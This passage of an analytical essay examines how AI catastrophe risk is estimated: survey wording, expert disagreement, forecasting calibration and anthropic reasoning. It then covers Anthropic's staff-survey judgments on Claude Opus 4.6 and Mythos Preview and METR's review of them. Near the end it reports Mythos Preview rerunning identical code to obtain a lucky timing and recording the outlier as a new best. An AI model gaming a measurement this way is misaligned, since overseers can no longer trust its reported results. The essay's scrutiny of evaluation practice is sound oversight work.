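The risk questions had similar problems. An earlier version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a mean probability of 16.2% that AI advances would cause human extinction or disempowerment. A different group of respondents, asked about the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control" advanced AI, gave a mean of 19.4%. Losing control of AI is only one way it could cause that outcome, so the second probability should be no higher than the first. The 3.2-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since its standard error is about 1.2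 points and the answers came out in the same order in 2022. This looks like what Tversky and Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy, in which a more specific story can seem more likely because it is easier to imagine, even though adding detail can't make it more probable.

All respondents also had to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean probability for extremely bad effects, "e.g. human extinction", was only 9%. Respondents had to assume that human-level AI would exist, which if anything should have raised the figure.

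The largest known effect was among members of the public. In a related study, college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI to be nearly a million times lower when the question included example odds of rare events, which is like the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million. The effect is probably much smaller among AI researchers, who are more used to numbers and may already have a view, but even a tenfold effect would matter.

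People who had worked out a probability carefully, or learned it from feedback, should give about the same answer to equivalent questions. Many respondents seem to have produced a number on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind, as people do when they guess a student's grades from how early she learned to read. Averaging thousands of answers cancels random errors but doesn't remove an effect the wording has on everyone.

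The median for extremely bad effects has also been suspiciously stable, at 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though the predicted date for machines doing every task moved 13 years closer between the last two surveys. Perhaps researchers think the danger doesn't depend on when such machines arrive. But 5% is also a natural number to give for something that seems unlikely and still worth worrying about. If that is why they chose it, the answers may reflect researchers' concern more than how likely they think extinction is. In the follow-up project, many skeptics considered even their own low estimates worryingly high, so concern and estimated probability can be only loosely connected.

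The wording of a survey question can raise or lower the estimates, and we don't know which wording, if any, produces accurate ones. This evidence therefore doesn't show that the estimates are too high.

### What disagreement can prove

By the end of the follow-up project, the worried group's median was about 167 times the skeptics'. Whatever probability the evidence really supports, at least one of the groups must be wrong by a factor of at least

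√167 ≈ 13

If the right figure is about 1.5%, both groups are wrong by a factor of 13, and if it is anything else, at least one group is wrong by more. So at most one group is close to the truth, and possibly neither is. Both were well informed and had thought about the question for weeks, so knowledge and effort don't guarantee a good estimate. Sarma and colleagues likewise found that people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when human-level AI will arrive.

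Disagreement among experts doesn't show who is wrong, so it is no more a reason to dismiss the danger than to dismiss the skeptics' reassurance. Averaging the estimates doesn't resolve the disagreement either, because the result depends on which average is used, and the disagreement gives no reason to prefer one. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean, which treats a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate as equally bad, is about 1.5%.

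Even waiting until 2100 might not settle the matter. If there is no catastrophe, the skeptics will have given a 99.88% chance to what happened and the worried group will have given 80%. Someone who began by trusting both groups equally should then put only a 56% chance on the skeptics having been right:

0.9988 / (0.9988 + 0.80) ≈ 56%

A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence for the worried group, but there might be nobody left to learn from it.

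### Who becomes an expert, and who answers

Survey results may be skewed because people choose their field partly based on what they already believe. Suppose 1,000 students have no real evidence about AI risk, and half of them guess that the chance of catastrophe is 20% while the other half guess 1%. If 10% of the first group and 1% of the second go into AI safety, the field gains 50 people who say 20% and five who say 1%. If their estimates don't change, these new members average about 18%, compared with 10.5% for all the students.

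The tournament may have attracted experts who were already worried about AI. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement, and the follow-up project's organizers looked there, among other places, for worried participants. In the Delphi study, experts could nominate themselves and rated only the risks they knew about, so the estimate for each risk comes from people who had chosen to work on it.

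Selection could make a survey of people who publish AI research underestimate the risk, just as it could make a survey of safety researchers overestimate it. People who think AI is likely to end in disaster may decide not to build it, and those who do build it have careers that depend on it being worthwhile.

Researchers also select themselves by choosing whether to answer a survey. Only 15% of those Grace and colleagues contacted took part. The invitations were vague about the topic and offered $50, which should have made it less likely that mainly worried people would respond. Most demographic groups responded at similar rates, which is reassuring, but similar rates can't show whether the worried members of each group were more likely to respond than the others.

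Each side also suspects that the other doesn't know the relevant research. When Grace and colleagues asked how far people's concerns about AI come from misunderstandings of AI research, 55% of respondents said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found some support for the idea that skeptics don't know the research on safety. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those contacted. Of these, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. The survey also asked about scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among experts familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the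 rest.

These relationships are weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The direction of cause and effect is also unclear, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The same is true in the larger survey, where researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Field also found that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so they may be worried partly because they are less aware of obstacles that would slow AI down.

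Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. If so, learning about the arguments should change people's minds. But participants' views barely changed after Field had them read a short passage, usually a warning about AI or other new technologies. That may be because the reading took only a few minutes, but the skeptics in the follow-up project also barely changed their views after weeks of work on the subject.

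## Statistical arguments about events that have never occurred

Survey estimates of AI catastrophe differ by factors of more than a hundred, so it would help to know whose to trust. We can judge rain forecasters by their records, but could any record show that someone is calibrated about an event that has never happened?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no record could show these probabilities to be reliable enough for that purpose. They accept that a one-off event can have a probability in principle, and they don't mind researchers or companies making such forecasts. They object to governments using the numbers to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing models openly, because a government owes the people it burdens a justification they could reasonably accept.

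### No past cases and no theory

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. These past cases are the reference class, and no choice of reference class is uniquely correct. For car accidents, a different choice might change the estimate by about 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder in politics. In 2015, no country had ever left the eurozone, so anyone forecasting a Greek exit had to decide whether it was most like a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency.

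People have tried comparing AI catastrophe to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these comparisons helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it. Forecasters can now follow trends that bear on whether it will be built, but not on whether people will lose control of it. The choice of comparison also seems to matter a lot, since the worried group and the skeptics in the follow-up to the 2022 tournament started from different comparisons and ended up with very different forecasts.

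A forecaster doesn't need past cases if a reliable theory implies the answer. Sherlock Holmes once put the chance of catching a suspect at two-thirds, because he had worked out that the man was searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Nobody has a theory like that for AI. Some forecasts of human-level AI depend on estimates of how much computing the brain does, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control such an AI.

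Theories can also be wrong, and with rare events this possibility can matter more than anything in the theory. Suppose a theory puts a risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it is badly mistaken and the risk is really one in a thousand. The overall risk is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or 11 times what the theory implies. The 1% can't come from the theory itself, so someone has to guess it.

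There are still good reasons to write down numbers. People who won't give one have to use words like "unlikely", which readers interpret very differently, and numbers can reveal mistakes that words hide. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and says such an attack would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These estimates are inconsistent, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is already ten times their overall estimate. Readers couldn't have found the inconsistency if the person had only said "negligible", "unlikely" and "worrying".

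Forecasters can also respond sensibly to evidence about events with few precedents. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, 13 days before the invasion. But those forecasters could follow news of troops gathering at the border, and they soon learned whether they were right. Expressing beliefs as numbers makes them easier to check and revise, but even explicit, consistent beliefs can be wrong.

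### Telling two forecasters apart

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a track record can't reveal skill at forecasting rare events. This answers forecasters who have neither past cases nor a theory, but who might ask us to trust them because they have been right about other things.

Two forecasters, F and G, predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor say F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. They derive these figures in a footnote from how fast F's advantage shrinks as G's minimum gets smaller, but they leave out the constants, so the calculation is worth redoing with the constants included.

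Let ε be G's minimum of 0.01. The forecasters differ only when the true probability p is below ε, and F's expected advantage on such a question is (ε − p)² under the Brier score. Averaging over all questions, including the 99% on which they agree, gives

Brier: ε³/3 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁷

Logarithmic: about ε²/4 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵

These advantages are tiny compared with the effects of luck. The variance V of a single score is 0.25 for the logarithmic rule and about 0.039 for the Brier rule, where the footnote uses 0.1 for both. If F and G each forecast n different events, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of √(2V/n). For F to have a 95% chance of finishing ahead, the expected advantage must be 1.645 times as large as that, so

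n = 2 × 1.645² × V / (advantage)²

This gives about 2 billion forecasts for the logarithmic score and 2 trillion for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor's Brier figure is close to this, but their logarithmic figure is too low by a factor of about 20.

However, the numbers are this large only because F and G answered different questions. If they answer the same questions, their scores are identical on 99% of them, and most of the luck cancels out. The test becomes even easier if every question is about an event with a true probability below 1%.

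| Test | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different events | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same events | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Same events, all below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

A test with a thousand questions would be expensive but possible. Nobody would know the true probabilities, but organizers could choose events that everyone considers unlikely. The events would also need to be mostly unrelated, unlike the tournament's four AI results. Large overestimates would show up with fewer questions. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, there is only a 5% chance that none will happen.

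A test that is too short rewards whoever gives the lowest probabilities. With ten questions from the last row of the table, there is a 95% chance that none of the events will happen. F would then beat G, but someone who said 0% every time would beat them both. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have this problem now. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the infinite logarithmic penalty for a wrong 0%, but that penalty applies only after a catastrophe has happened. Until then, the forecasters who gave the lowest probabilities score best.

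Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push uncertain forecasters toward the high end of their range. A forecaster might think a risk is equally likely to be 1%, 0.01% or one in a million. A proper scoring rule rewards them for reporting the average, about 0.34%, although Narayanan and Kapoor think the median of 0.01% might better match what we mean by the forecaster's true belief. But the average isn't inflated, because among 3,000 such risks, a thousand of each size, about ten would come true. That matches the average of 0.34%, whereas the median implies fewer than one.

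Earthquake researchers already compare forecasts of rare events. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) considered 10,000 combinations of place, time and magnitude, each with a 0.1% chance of an earthquake. One forecast gave the correct probability and a rival gave a third of it. The paper declared a winner only if a confidence interval ruled out a tie. The correct forecast won 30% of the time under the logarithmic score and 21% under the Brier score. The wrong forecast almost never won under either, and the remaining comparisons had no winner. Even a fairly large test therefore usually fails to detect a threefold error, though a larger one could detect it.

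Skill at forecasting rare events is therefore hard but not impossible to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger case for doubting that it would carry over to AI. We wouldn't believe a brilliant election forecaster who announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year. Someone's forecasts on a thousand questions about earthquakes, coups and factory explosions could show whether they habitually exaggerate or dismiss unlikely dangers. That would be worth knowing about both AI skeptics and people worried about AI, but it wouldn't show that either group understands AI.

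### Ten model generations without a catastrophe

People who feel reassured about AI often point out that nothing terrible has happened so far. Small medical trials often end with no serious side effects, so medical researchers have a standard way to work out how much reassurance such a record justifies.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the limit. If each patient has a chance π of being harmed, the chance that n patients all escape harm is (1 − π)ⁿ. The highest risk that the trial can't exclude at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

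π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

One example is cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses any hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. This result is strong enough to justify a larger trial but far too weak to show that the combination is harmless.

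For ten generations of AI models without a catastrophe, the formula gives an upper limit of 26% on the risk per generation. If each generation had a 26% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be a 5% chance of getting through ten without one. The record alone can't rule out a risk that high, but it doesn't show that the risk is likely to be anywhere near 26%. To bring the limit below 1%, we would need about 300 generations without a catastrophe.

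The absence of an event so far is some evidence that its risk is low. If the risk per generation is either 10% or 0.1%, and the two figures seem equally likely at first, ten generations without the event raise the probability of the lower figure from 50% to 74%. The chance of such a record is 35% at the higher risk and 99% at the lower, so the odds shift toward the lower figure by a factor of 2.8.

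People have had billions of harmless conversations with AI, but counting these instead of ten cases divides the same history into smaller pieces, which lowers the risk per piece without making the future any safer. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule of three for larger samples: after n cases without harm, the 95% upper limit on the risk per case is about 3/n. After a billion harmless conversations, the limit is three in a billion per conversation, which would still allow an average of three catastrophes over the next billion conversations.

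These formulas also assume that the risk is constant and that the cases are independent. Constant risk is doubtful because each generation of AI is more capable than the last. Suppose the risk of catastrophe was 0.01% for the first generation and doubled with each new one. There would be a 90% chance of getting through ten generations without a catastrophe, but the 11th would have a 10% risk. The risk could also fall if safeguards improved faster than capabilities, in which case the old record would make the future look too dangerous. We couldn't tell from ten generations without a catastrophe whether the risk was rising or falling.

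*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that we should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for harms before taking comfort from a report of none. A catastrophe would be hard to miss, but people could more easily overlook the smaller failures that might warn of one.

### Can survivors learn from having survived?

Extinction raises a further problem because no one would survive to observe it. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out in *How Unlikely Is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that life on Earth having survived for nearly 4 billion years doesn't by itself show that events capable of destroying it are very rare. Even if such events were common, anyone able to consider the question would be on a planet that had escaped them.

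*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) illustrates the claim with supervolcanoes. Suppose an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Of 1,000 such planets, 500 have no eruption, and 50 of the other 500 survive one. Only 50 of the 550 planets with survivors, or 9%, have had an eruption. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the true risk is 5.5 times what the survivors would estimate. If nobody could survive the event, no planet with survivors would have a record of one, and they say we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history.

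Some people feared that high-energy collisions in particle accelerators might destroy the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without doing so. Ćirković and colleagues argue that this isn't reassuring, because if the Earth had been destroyed, we wouldn't be here to observe it. They prefer Tegmark and Bostrom's argument, which relies on the Earth having formed fairly late. If cosmic disasters were common, most observers would find themselves on planets that had formed early, so the Earth's late formation suggests that such disasters are rare.

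Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this reasoning is mistaken because survival is evidence that the risk is low. We can check this by adding safer, "quiet" planets to the example. Dangerous planets have a 50% chance of an eruption in each period, and quiet planets have a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%). As before, humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. We start with 100,000 planets of each kind and wait 11 periods.

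| | Dangerous planets | Quiet planets |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Still inhabited after 11 periods | 139 | 39,103 |
| Still inhabited, with exactly one past eruption | 54 | 3,855 |

Hardly anyone survives on the dangerous planets, so a person who finds one eruption in the record and knows nothing else about their planet should be about 99% sure that it is a quiet one, where the true rate matches the record. The few survivors on dangerous planets do tend to see a misleading record, averaging one eruption in 11 periods when they should expect five or six. Ćirković and colleagues' factor of 5.5 is correct for people who already know they live on a dangerous planet, but those people don't need to estimate the risk. Thomas compares the error to ignoring how common a disease is when interpreting a test result. *Against Anthropic Shadow* similarly argues that even if survivors'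 estimates could be biased on average over many reruns of a planet's history, it doesn't follow that survivors should correct for the bias.

Thomas also imagines a Martian, Jill, who studies the Earth's volcanoes from a safe distance. If the Earth had been destroyed, she would have seen it, so she can treat its survival as ordinary evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack, on Earth, has the same facts, except that he also knows he is Jack, and it is hard to see how that could be evidence about volcanoes. Philosophers disagree about how facts like "I am Jack" should affect probabilities, and Thomas acknowledges that part of the argument depends on this question. Whatever the answer, it seems right to me that two people with the same geological record shouldn't need different volcano forecasts.

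The dispute makes little practical difference for AI because the record is so short. If Thomas is right, ten model generations without extinction shift the odds toward a 0.1% risk per generation, and away from a 10% risk, by the factor of 2.8 calculated above. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, they don't shift the odds at all. Most of the uncertainty remains either way. Many AI catastrophes would also leave plenty of survivors, and nobody thinks the problem arises in those cases.

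### Extrapolating from small accidents

Scientists can estimate the risk from giant asteroids even though nobody has ever seen one hit the Earth. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that researchers can use thousands of small impacts to see how frequency falls as size increases, then extend the pattern to larger sizes. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide.

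We could try to estimate how often extreme AI accidents will happen from how often smaller ones do, but the estimate would depend heavily on how quickly incidents become rarer as damage increases. Suppose 100 incidents a year each cause more than $1 million in damage, and each time the damage threshold rises tenfold, 10% as many incidents exceed it. Incidents causing more than $100 billion would then happen about once in 1,000 years. If the figure were 16% instead of 10%, they would happen about once a century, and if it were 6.3%, about once in 10,000 years. A few years of data on small incidents might not distinguish these patterns, and the pattern could change as models improve.

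Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish forecasts by how they treat extreme events. Someone could be badly wrong about the worst accidents and still have an expected score almost as good as a perfect forecaster's. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) raises further doubts about using proper scoring rules for extremes.

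The more basic problem is that losing control of an AI system may not be a larger version of a chatbot giving bad legal advice, whereas a large asteroid does much the same thing as a small one, with more energy. Extrapolation looks more reasonable for harms that come in a range of sizes, such as cyberattacks. Astronomers can also check their estimates by searching the sky for asteroids. The nearest equivalent for AI is to examine the models, which currently gives much less certain answers.

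### Splitting a catastrophe into steps

A catastrophe may have no precedent even though some of the steps leading to it happen often. For AI to cause a deadly epidemic by helping a novice, the novice has to want to cause one, the safeguards have to fail, the model has to give useful help, the novice has to succeed in the laboratory, and the disease has to spread. Researchers can test the model's knowledge, the safeguards and the laboratory step, and learn the results within days or months. They get much less feedback on how many people would try or how far a new disease would spread.

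This is probably the most useful of these methods for AI, because people can develop skill at some of the steps. It can also correct mistakes. For example, the trial with 153 novices showed that scoring high on a virology test and giving practical help are separate steps.

Multiplying the steps' probabilities together is riskier because errors compound. If five steps each have a 30% chance, given the ones before, the overall chance is 0.24%. Someone who estimates 50% for each gets 3.1%, about 13 times too high, and someone who estimates 20% gets 0.03%, almost eight times too low. Ignoring connections between steps can cause larger errors. Five safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together one time in 100,000 if they were independent, but 10% of the time if the same trick defeats all of them. If the last step has no feedback and its probability could be anything from 0.001%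 to 1%, the overall estimate is uncertain by a factor of 1,000 however well researchers measure the other steps.

Even a perfect calculation covers only one route to disaster. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that the deepest difficulty with AI is that nobody can list everything that might go wrong. A new medicine may damage the liver, but doctors know how to recognise and count such damage. Many AI harms, by contrast, are ones nobody has imagined, and people tend to expect only the kinds of disaster they have already seen.

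Carpenter and colleagues propose a method based on terrorism insurance. The US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium from a specified street corner in Atlanta, with the wind speed and direction given. For AI, one team would write scenarios in similar detail, and an independent team would estimate their probability and cost. Both teams would repeat the process as new scenarios emerged. In Carpenter and colleagues' mathematical model, the method improves on estimates based only on past events.

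Separating the teams is a good idea, since people who have spent weeks on a story may find it too convincing. But vivid detail can also make a story seem more likely to the people estimating its probability, and they would have no more feedback about AI catastrophes than anyone else. The method seems better for finding overlooked dangers than for estimating their probabilities accurately.

### Separating evidence from ignorance

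A forecaster who says 50% may have strong evidence on both sides or no evidence at all. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes reporting these two cases separately.

Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one side definitely has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Four sides could have a star, including the three hidden ones, so what Lohn calls Plausibility is 4/6. Neither number requires an assumption about the hidden sides, but the probability of rolling a star does. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3. If you assume that each hidden side is equally likely to be starred or blank, it is 5/12.

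Lohn writes each judgment as three numbers that add up to 1: the evidence for the event (C), the evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I). Then

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

Probability = C / (C + N)

For the die, the three numbers are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Lohn uses the same method to show how the worried and skeptical groups in the follow-up project could differ by a factor of 250, using their estimates from before the discussions, without disagreeing about the evidence *for* catastrophe:

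| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Worried group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | almost 100% |

In this version, the groups disagree only about how much evidence there is that things will be fine. Lohn made up these figures, and thinks the real groups probably disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe too. The researchers didn't ask, so nobody knows how much of the gap came from each source. Asking experts separately about the evidence on each side would take very little effort.

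The calculations become less convincing when they combine experts' judgments. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If they assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If they assign it to there being no catastrophe, their combined Belief is 4.2% under one standard rule and 3% under another. Lohn admits that the choice of rule can produce strange results, and that Belief and Plausibility may be no more accurate than probabilities. An expert's estimate of the strength of the evidence can be as much a hunch as an estimate of probability.

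For AI, the method's main benefit is that it shows how little people know. It can also mislead anyone who reads only one of its two figures, Belief and Plausibility. When people know very little, the same lack of evidence puts Belief close to zero, which sounds reassuring, and Plausibility close to 100%, which sounds alarming.

### The same standard for reassurance

The lack of calibration weakens an expert's feeling that AI will be fine as much as a feeling that it will end badly. If anything, a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% would need a longer track record than someone who puts it at 20% to show that the estimate was right.

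Narayanan and Kapoor don't fully apply this argument to their own conclusions. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a forecast about an event with no reference class. A reader pointed out in a comment on the essay that the uncertainty is no more reason to think the risk is low than to think it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor examine high estimates more closely than low ones because people use the high ones to argue for limits on freedom, and they think those people should carry the burden of proof. That is a reasonable political principle about who has to justify a policy, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. Someone could just as reasonably require companies to justify exposing the public to danger.

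The lack of calibration doesn't settle what to do, either. Consider a precaution that costs $1 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a $10 trillion disaster. It is worth buying, on average, if the chance of the disaster is above 0.1%. Two people who put the chance at 0.5% and 20% should therefore both buy it, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 40. Someone who puts it at 0.01% shouldn't. Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that would be helpful even if the risk were negligible, and the same reader asks whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high. Some precautions would help in both cases. For the others, people have to decide whether they would rather risk taking a precaution that wasn't needed or skipping one that was.

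## How AI companies use staff judgment in safety decisions

When AI companies finish a model, they have to decide whether to release it before anyone knows what it will do in the world. Automated tests used to make this decision easier, because a model that couldn't do a few hours of an engineer's work clearly couldn't replace the engineer. By early 2026, models were passing those tests, and Anthropic based one of its main safety findings on the opinions of its staff. Most of the documented cases come from Anthropic because it publishes its reasoning at length. Companies that publish less may rely on staff judgment just as much.

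### Sixteen opinions about Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its safety policy included a capability threshold for AI research. A model would cross the threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic worries that such a model could speed up AI progress until the company's methods of assessing risk can't keep up.

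Anthropic had built automated research tasks to rule out that a model could replace an entry-level researcher, but Opus 4.6 did so well on most of them that they no longer helped. On a task about making code run faster, it achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental set of tools. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup on that task with 40 hours of expert work. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months if the company improved the tools around it.

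| Answer | Staff |
|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months (less than a 50% chance) | 11 |
| Likely with three months of improvements | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

Anthropic then contacted the five people who hadn't answered "unlikely". Some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with this one. For example, someone might have said the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five had either been judging an easier or different threshold or lowered their assessment of the model on reflection. In its February risk report, the company wrote that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

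Anthropic went back only to the people whose answers pointed to danger. Asking again was reasonable, since people misread survey questions, but asking only this group biases the count. Suppose three of the 16 would say yes after careful thought, and one person in five ticks the wrong box, in either direction. On average, five people will say yes at first, made up of 2.4 of the three who should and 2.6 of the other 13. Going back to those five corrects the 2.6 mistaken yeses but misses the 0.6 mistaken noes, so the final count is 2.4 when it should be three. This bias is small but would grow if people felt any pressure to agree with the colleague who contacted them.

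The choice of participants matters too. Anthropic's earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users of its models, who know them best but may have work that is unusually easy to automate. This time it included people from general research and infrastructure. Their estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, and were lower than in the earlier surveys. Different jobs could explain some of that range, but we would expect less variation if people could judge the effect reliably.

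Anthropic acknowledged that its case was "more tenuous than for any previous model". A model over the threshold would have needed a written case explaining how the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own aims. Anthropic prepared such a report anyway, so that complying with its policy wouldn't depend on a subjective judgment. An easy precaution can be worth taking even when nobody is sure it is necessary, as with X-rays for suspected pneumonia.

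### What METR made of the survey

METR, which had run the trial of AI's effect on experienced developers, reviewed Anthropic's argument that spring. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating any dangerous field of research.

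The answer options were one of the most serious problems. The lowest option was "less than 50%". If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance, all 16 would have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic could have truthfully reported a unanimous result, even though a 40% chance is not very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people write any percentage. Because the question had a three-month deadline, exact percentages would also have let Anthropic start to find out by May which of its staff were well calibrated.

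METR also objected to the framing. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this might nudge people toward low answers. But it also doubted that staff could judge AI's effect on their own work, and the developers in its trial had credited AI with a speedup that didn't exist. The two biases may have partly cancelled out, so we can't assume that the survey understated Opus 4.6's capabilities.

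Anthropic told METR that one of the five people it contacted had never directly said that the model fell short, because this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought a more accurate report would list 15 answers below 50% and one person who hadn't answered the question. METR (2026) published two versions of its review in May, one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

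Anthropic asked its staff about something they could picture, a new colleague, and used the answers for a harder question about the pace of a whole field. Even perfect answers wouldn't have settled that question, because AI could speed up research enormously without replacing anyone. METR imagines AI doing all the engineering, running all the experiments and analyzing all the results, while people only decide what to study. Progress could then become dangerously fast even though every researcher still had a job.

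METR's position also had limits. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it asked for no redactions, and METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. METR also had evidence from months of public use, which didn't exist when Anthropic had to decide. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had been right to release the model, but that its process was breaking down and would not reliably give the right answer for later models. We can't tell from a good outcome alone whether the process worked or Anthropic was lucky.

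### Mythos Preview and the judgment that was hard to explain

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described its test scores as a striking leap over Opus 4.6. It withheld the model from general release, mainly because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers. That ability is easy to verify by checking whether an exploit works, but research ability was much harder to judge.

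Anthropic surveyed 18 people. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of becoming one after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, as had happened with an earlier survey, but it didn't do so.

If those were five different people, 28% of the sample thought that replacement was at least as likely as not, compared with 31% for Opus 4.6 before the follow-ups. The share therefore barely changed, despite what Anthropic considered a large jump in ability. Perhaps staff had raised their standards as the models improved, or the jump mattered less for research than for other work. The samples were also too small to show much. Even if the true share had risen to 40%, a random sample of 18 would include five or fewer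 people with this view about a fifth of the time.

By then, Anthropic had changed its policy, and the survey's question no longer matched the threshold. A model would now cross the threshold if it could replace *all* of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerated AI progress, roughly by fitting two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did neither, mainly because staff had used it extensively and it didn't seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. It called this "a qualitative judgment made by our Responsible Scaling Officer". The officer, who makes the final determination under the policy, had drawn on conversations with employees and observations of their work. Anthropic considered the judgment well informed but admitted that its basis was hard to make clear to anyone else.

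Being unable to explain a judgment doesn't make it wrong. A nurse who senses an infection in an infant before the blood test comes back may be equally unable to say why. But the nurse has seen many infants, some of whom turned out to be ill. The officer has had only a handful of frontier models to judge, and Anthropic has concluded that none of them could replace its researchers. Someone who always said "not yet" would have the same record, so that record can't show whether the officer would recognize a model that could replace them.

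Anthropic tried to convey the intuition with examples. In one, after Mythos Preview had finished making some code faster, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded one of the outliers as a new best. In another, it confidently gave two contradictory explanations for a piece of software's behavior, when a single test would have settled the question. The examples show why nobody would want to hire Mythos Preview as a researcher, but Anthropic picked them to illustrate its conclusion, and they don't show how often such failures occurred.

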